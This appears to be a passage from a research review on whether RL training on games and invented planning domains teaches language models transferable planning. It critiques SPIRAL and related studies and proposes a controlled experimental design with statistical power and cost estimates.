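The most favourable results come from games. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models by having them play Tic-Tac-Toe, a three-card version of poker and a simple trading game against themselves. Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Models already trained to follow instructions or to reason gained much less (2.0 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 1.4 for a DeepSeek-R1-Distill model). Training on mathematics produces the same pattern, and higher benchmark scores don't show that planning transferred. *Play to Generalize* (2025), which trained on visual games such as Snake, also suggests that sequential planning transferred, but it too relies on mathematics scores.

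*SPIRAL* also tested its models on new games, which is more relevant to planning. The table shows how often they beat Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Player | Tic-Tac-Toe (trained) | Snake (new) | Pig Dice (new) | Truth and Deception (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 24.5% | | | |
| Pretrained starting model | 17.5% | 7.8% | 0.2% | 49.6% |
| Instruct model, no game training | 52.7% | 25.2% | 97.6% | 75.5% |
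| After training on three games | 54.3% | 31.6% | 99.8% | 84.0% |

The rise in Pig Dice win rate from 0.2% to 99.8% is not a sign of planning, because Gemini was evidently such a weak opponent that a model only had to play properly to win. The starting model probably lost many games by failing to make legal moves, since it did worse than random play at Tic-Tac-Toe. An Instruct model with no game training won 97.6% of its Pig Dice games. Even the model trained only on the trading game beat Gemini 98.6% of the time, although it won only 1.1% of its Pig Dice games against the models trained on the other two games.

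The trained model beat the Instruct model by six points in Snake and by about nine in Truth and Deception. These leads are more believable as gains in skill. Snake in particular rewards looking ahead, since a careless turn can trap the player several moves later. However, the researchers did not start from the Instruct model, so the comparison can't show how much their training would have improved its play.

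Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. *Stratagem* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) ran *SPIRAL*'s public code on the same pretrained model, whose score on AMC 2023 fell from 50% to 45%. *SPIRAL* had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6%. AMC 2023 has only 40 questions, so a five-point loss is two questions, but a 19-point gain should have been visible. *Stratagem*'s own method, which adds rewards from GPT-4 for reasoning that is abstract and builds on earlier turns, reached 60% on AMC and won 35% of its Snake games against Gemini 2.0 Flash. The model trained with *SPIRAL*'s code won 15%, about half the rate *SPIRAL* had reported. Each game had only ten matches, though, so the gap between the two methods in Snake is about two wins.

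## A study design that separates planning from other effects

A model that does better on an unfamiliar planning task may plan better, make fewer slips, or word its actions correctly. Most studies rule out only one or two such explanations. The design proposed below combines their controls in one experiment, which none of the studies discussed so far has run in full.

### The training runs

All runs start from the same model and use the same settings. The training problems come from a program that generates planning domains. It creates objects, actions and rules, gives them meaningless names, and sets a starting state and a goal. The model answers with a list of actions, and a validator checks whether they follow the rules and reach the goal.

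| Training run | What the model practises | What earns a reward | What the run controls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Finding actions that reach the goal | A plan that works | – |
| No lookahead | Following a fixed procedure in the same domains | The correct list of actions | Reading rules, tracking changes, writing long answers |
| Random rewards | The planning problems | A coin flip | Habits and memories that almost any RL brings out |
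| Format only | The planning problems | Any readable list of actions | Answer format |
| SFT | Worked solutions to the planning problems | No reward, only imitation | Practice without RL |

The no-lookahead run is the most important control and the hardest to build. One way to build it is to keep the rules and the starting state but replace the goal with a ranked list of actions. At each step, the model must take the first action on the list that the rules allow, stopping after, say, 12 steps. The model still reads the same rules, tracks the same kind of changes and writes an answer of the same form and length, but it never has to choose an action for its later consequences.

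Wang and colleagues built a similar control for ScaleLogic. They rewrote its simplest problems in the wording of the harder ones, adding phrases like "and True" that don't affect the logic. At depth 24, the model needed 20 training steps to master the original problems, 25 for the rewritten ones and 95 for problems with real "and" conditions. Wording therefore explained little of the difference in difficulty.

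The two sets of problems should also be about equally hard for the starting model, so that both give GRPO a similar training signal. Response lengths may still diverge during training, so researchers should compare the runs after equal numbers of steps and again after equal numbers of generated tokens. These two comparisons can give opposite results. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a reward that scores each part of a solution by sampling continuations from it. It led ordinary GRPO by 1.5 points after equal numbers of updates, but trailed by 14.3 points after equal numbers of tokens, because the extra samples used 91% of the tokens.

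The choice of training solutions matters a great deal for the SFT run. Training on short proofs damaged the ScaleLogic model, while training on a stronger model's exploratory solutions helped with olympiad mathematics. The starting model's own correct solutions are a reasonable compromise because they don't introduce a teacher's reasoning, but the model has no correct solutions to the hardest problems.

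No training run should include problems from a field used to test transfer. Maniparambil and colleagues point out that Enigmata, an earlier project with 36 types of puzzle, also trained on mathematics, which makes it hard to attribute its gains in mathematics to the puzzles.

Researchers should repeat the whole set of experiments with a pretrained model, a version tuned to follow instructions, and a version already tuned to reason, preferably all from one model family. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares a pretrained Qwen model with an instruction-tuned Gemma model, which differ in developer as well as tuning.

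The models must also be able to learn the training task. In *Witness* (2026), a study of RL on 22 games with hidden rules, a 27-billion-parameter model improved on rules that weren't in its training. A 9-billion-parameter model didn't improve even on the training games, so its result can't show whether a learned skill would transfer.

Finally, the researchers test each starting model without further training. They give it good worked examples in the prompt, and the same number of samples and the same token limits as the trained models. If it has a thinking mode, they should test that too.

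### Three tests and a measure of step accuracy

The trained models and their starting models take three tests:

- planning in new domains, with rules and names that the program invents after training
- the ranked-list task in those new domains, which has the same format but needs no planning
- planning in a different format, such as arranging a trip described in ordinary language

Zhang and colleagues' study of solver feedback used trip and calendar questions from the NATURAL PLAN benchmark and marked answers by exact match. A better test would use new questions, which can't have leaked into the training data, and a marking program that accepts any valid schedule, since a good plan may differ from the reference.

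To grade the planning problems by difficulty, researchers need a search program that finds the shortest plan. Belcamino and colleagues used a planner that returns any valid plan, not necessarily the shortest. Such plans are good enough for training examples, but their length is a poor measure of difficulty. Some problems should also have plans short enough for the starting model to find, to avoid a floor effect.

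A gain that grows with plan length isn't enough to show better planning, because higher step accuracy also helps more on longer plans. Once researchers have measured step accuracy on plans that they supply, they can remove its effect:

share of workable plans = success rate / (step accuracy)^(number of steps)

Suppose success on 20-step problems rises from 25% to 38%. If step accuracy stayed at 97%, the share of workable plans rose from 46% to 70%. If step accuracy rose from 97% to 99%, the share of workable plans stayed at 46% and the whole gain came from fewer errors in carrying out the steps. The calculation is approximate because a model may carry out its own plans more or less accurately than someone else's.

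Singh and colleagues found that when their checking program also accepted answers outside the box, models gradually stopped using the box during training. A strict program prevented this without lowering accuracy. Training should therefore reward correct answers only when they are in the exact format, and the researchers should later score the stored test responses with both a strict and a lenient extractor.

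### What each pattern of results would mean

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Scores rise after every kind of training, including random rewards | An existing habit, ability or memory |
| The gain disappears with a second extractor | Answer format |
| The starting model catches up when it gets worked examples | Elicitation that a prompt can achieve |
| The gain disappears at equal token limits | Longer answers, which may include useful checking |
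| Only the purely pretrained model gains | Learning to follow instructions and finish an answer |
| The SFT run gains as much as the planning run | Practice with the problems, with or without RL |
| The planning and no-lookahead runs gain equally | Better reading of rules or tracking of changes |
| The planning run's lead grows with plan length, but so does the effect of its higher step accuracy | Fewer slips |
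| The lead grows with plan length at fixed step accuracy, but only in the trained format | Better planning that depends on the format |
| The same lead also appears in the different format | Transferred planning |
| The planning run improves in its training domains but not in new ones | No transfer, or a test that is too hard |

Several explanations can be true at once. Suppose the planning run gains 12 points in new domains, the no-lookahead run 8 and the format-only run 3. A reasonable first estimate is that about 4 points come from planning, 3 from format and 5 from other skills that both kinds of problem require. This estimate assumes the effects add up. They may not, because a model that tracks changes well may also benefit more from a good plan. Each run's score should also be compared with the starting model's, in case a control run damaged the model.

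### How many problems and how many runs

The main comparison is between the planning run and the no-lookahead run on the same new problems. Only problems that exactly one of the two models solves help to show which is better. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of video question answering, gives the standard formula for the smallest difference that such a test can reliably detect:

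smallest detectable difference = (1.960 + 0.842) × √(d / N)

Here d is the share of problems on which the models disagree and N is the number of problems. The first number corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm. The second corresponds to 80% power, which means that a real difference of this size would show up as significant four times out of five. Solving for N gives

N = 7.85 × d / difference²

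Researchers need about 1,740 problems (7.85 × 0.20 / 0.03²) to detect a 3-point gain when the models disagree on 20% of problems. They need nine times as many to detect a 1-point gain at the same disagreement rate.

The figure of 1,740 problems is a minimum. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that correcting for several comparisons raises the number. With five comparisons and the simplest correction, it becomes about 2,600. Testing whether the gain is larger on long plans than on short ones requires even more problems. If half are long and half are short, detecting a 3-point difference between the two gains takes about 7,000.

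Problems from the same domain also tend to produce similar results, so each adds less information than an independent problem would. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for this kind of grouping tripled the standard error on one reading test. Suppose the difference between the two models has a correlation of 0.02 among problems from the same domain. Researchers would then need about 4,700 problems in total with 87 per domain, but only about 2,050 with ten per domain. The program should therefore create many domains with a few problems in each.

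More problems don't help with another source of error, which is that two training runs with identical settings produce different models. If s is the standard deviation between such runs and R is the number of runs of each kind, then roughly

(standard error)² = 2s² / R + d / N

With 1,740 problems, five runs of each kind and an s of 2 points, the smallest detectable difference rises from 3 points to about 4.6.

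Published values of s vary widely. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), s was about half a point for an average over six mathematics benchmarks. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), it was 4.4 points, larger than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe in that study. If s is 4.4 points, detecting a 3-point gain would take about 34 runs of each kind, even with unlimited problems. The 4.4 estimate came from three runs, which are too few to measure s precisely (the 95% interval was 2.3 to 27.7), so a pilot with more runs should come before the main study.

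Every model should answer the same test questions. In an early 55-run experiment by Mao and colleagues, the training seed also determined the test questions, so differences between seeds reflected both randomness in training and the choice of questions. Singh and colleagues used a better design, in which the methods being compared shared training prompts and test samples under each seed. They checked their main results by resampling both seeds and problems. They also decided beforehand which differences were small enough to count as no difference, usually those within 2 points either way. Without such a margin, a result that isn't significant may only mean that the study was too small.

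### Tu and colleagues' reporting standard

Tu and colleagues propose a minimum standard for any claim that RLVR improved a benchmark score. It has three parts:

- **Equal sampling.** Both models get the same number of samples and the same decoding settings. The report includes a curve of accuracy against the number of samples, and results from at least three random seeds with their spread.
- **Confidence and unanswered questions.** The report states how many questions each model left unanswered, how accurate both were on the questions they both attempted, and how well their confidence matched their accuracy. If a language model does the marking, the researchers rescore the same answers with reworded instructions.
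- **Contamination.** The researchers search the training data for test questions where they can, give the models partial questions to complete, and include at least one benchmark that shows no sign of memorisation.

This standard would catch many of the problems in published results, and is practical because it requires no new training. For the same reason, it can't establish transfer. A model trained on puzzles could meet every requirement even if its whole gain in mathematics came from writing answers in a box. The standard doesn't require a second extractor, a control run or a comparison at equal response length. The three seeds it requires can all come from one trained model, so they needn't reflect variation between training runs. Elsewhere in the paper, Tu and colleagues write that the standard also requires either a reward for following instructions or a separate test of instruction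 following, but their final list omits this.

Lyu recommends three additions that also need no training: naming the extractor, reporting how often it finds an answer in the starting model's responses, and scoring the same responses with a second extractor. A study needs these additions and the control runs to support a claim of transfer. A claim about planning also requires the no-lookahead run and separate figures for step accuracy.

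### The closest existing studies

The training runs in the ScaleLogic study come closest to separating planning from other effects because they include random-reward, format-only and SFT controls. However, Wang and colleagues had no run with correct rewards on problems that need no search, and they measured transfer on mathematics and science benchmarks, where a gain could have causes other than better planning.

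Singh and colleagues come closest to this design in their statistics. They trained 1,668 models and wrote down their hypotheses and main comparisons before each study, but they trained and tested in mathematics.

Sagtani and Garg (2026) ran a much smaller study with a similar structure in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They taught a 3B model to diagnose faults in AI training jobs, using SFT, RL, or SFT followed by RL. Before the main run, they set aside an unused test set and decided how they would describe each size of effect. On that set, SFT raised the score from 34.0% to 85.5%. Adding RL brought a further 0.33 points on the problem types they had chosen in advance, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.68. They had agreed to call an effect of this size "modest but measurable".

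Even that may be too strong. The interval covers variation between tasks, but they trained each model only once, and a third of a point is well within the usual variation between runs. The test set also varied the wording and details of familiar faults, so it wasn't a new domain. They attribute the small gain to the model often making the same mistake in every sample after SFT, which leaves GRPO with little to learn from. A study of planning that starts with SFT could fail to find transfer for the same reason.

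Long studies also change along the way. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026), which trained models to judge whether evidence is sufficient, labels each prediction as original, added later or made after seeing the data. It also set a limit in advance on how much a placebo could change the result. Both practices would suit this design.

### What it would cost

The design applies five kinds of training to three starting models and runs each combination five times, for a total of 75 training runs. Yin and colleagues, whose main model had four billion parameters, report 20 to 27 GPU-hours per run. At that rate, the design needs 1,500 to 2,000 GPU-hours, not much more than the 1,468 that Singh and colleagues used for their many short runs. Sagtani and Garg paid about a dollar per GPU-hour, so the training might cost a few thousand dollars on similar hardware. Larger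 models or longer answers would quickly raise the cost.

Testing adds to the compute required. Each model gives eight answers to each of 1,740 problems in each of three tests, or about 42,000 responses, roughly a fifth as many as in ScaleLogic's training run to depth 8. Building the matched problems and checking that the generator makes no mistakes is probably the larger demand, because people have to do that work.

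A laboratory with less money could begin with one starting model and only the planning and no-lookahead runs. If the planning run does no better than the no-lookahead run in new domains, and the test was easy enough to reveal a difference, there is little reason to run the other controls. The researchers should commit to this order in advance, so that they don't keep adding runs until they get a favourable result.

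### What would remain unknown

The design tests whether a model can solve the problems but doesn't show how it solves them. A model might pass by simulating several possible futures, or by using learned rules of thumb, such as undoing whatever blocks the goal, that work in most invented domains. Problems in which the usual rule of thumb fails would help distinguish the two. The model's written reasoning is not reliable evidence of either, so direct evidence would have to come from inside the network. For example, researchers could find where the network represents future states and check whether altering those representations changes the model's choice of action.

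The design also would not fully separate new skills from old ones. Invented names and rules prevent a model from recalling an answer, but RL may still only elicit a skill that the model learned in pretraining. Researchers can control what a model learns in pretraining if they do the pretraining themselves. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) trains models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on a known collection of human chess games, then applies RL on chess puzzles. However, these models can't be tested on law or medicine.

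Results from models with a few billion parameters may not hold for the largest ones. *Witness* found a clear difference between models with 9 and 27 billion parameters, and the strongest models are probably much larger and trained with RL on many more kinds of task. Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment on the strongest models because they don't have the starting models or the training data. The developers have both and could run at least the planning and no-lookahead comparison.
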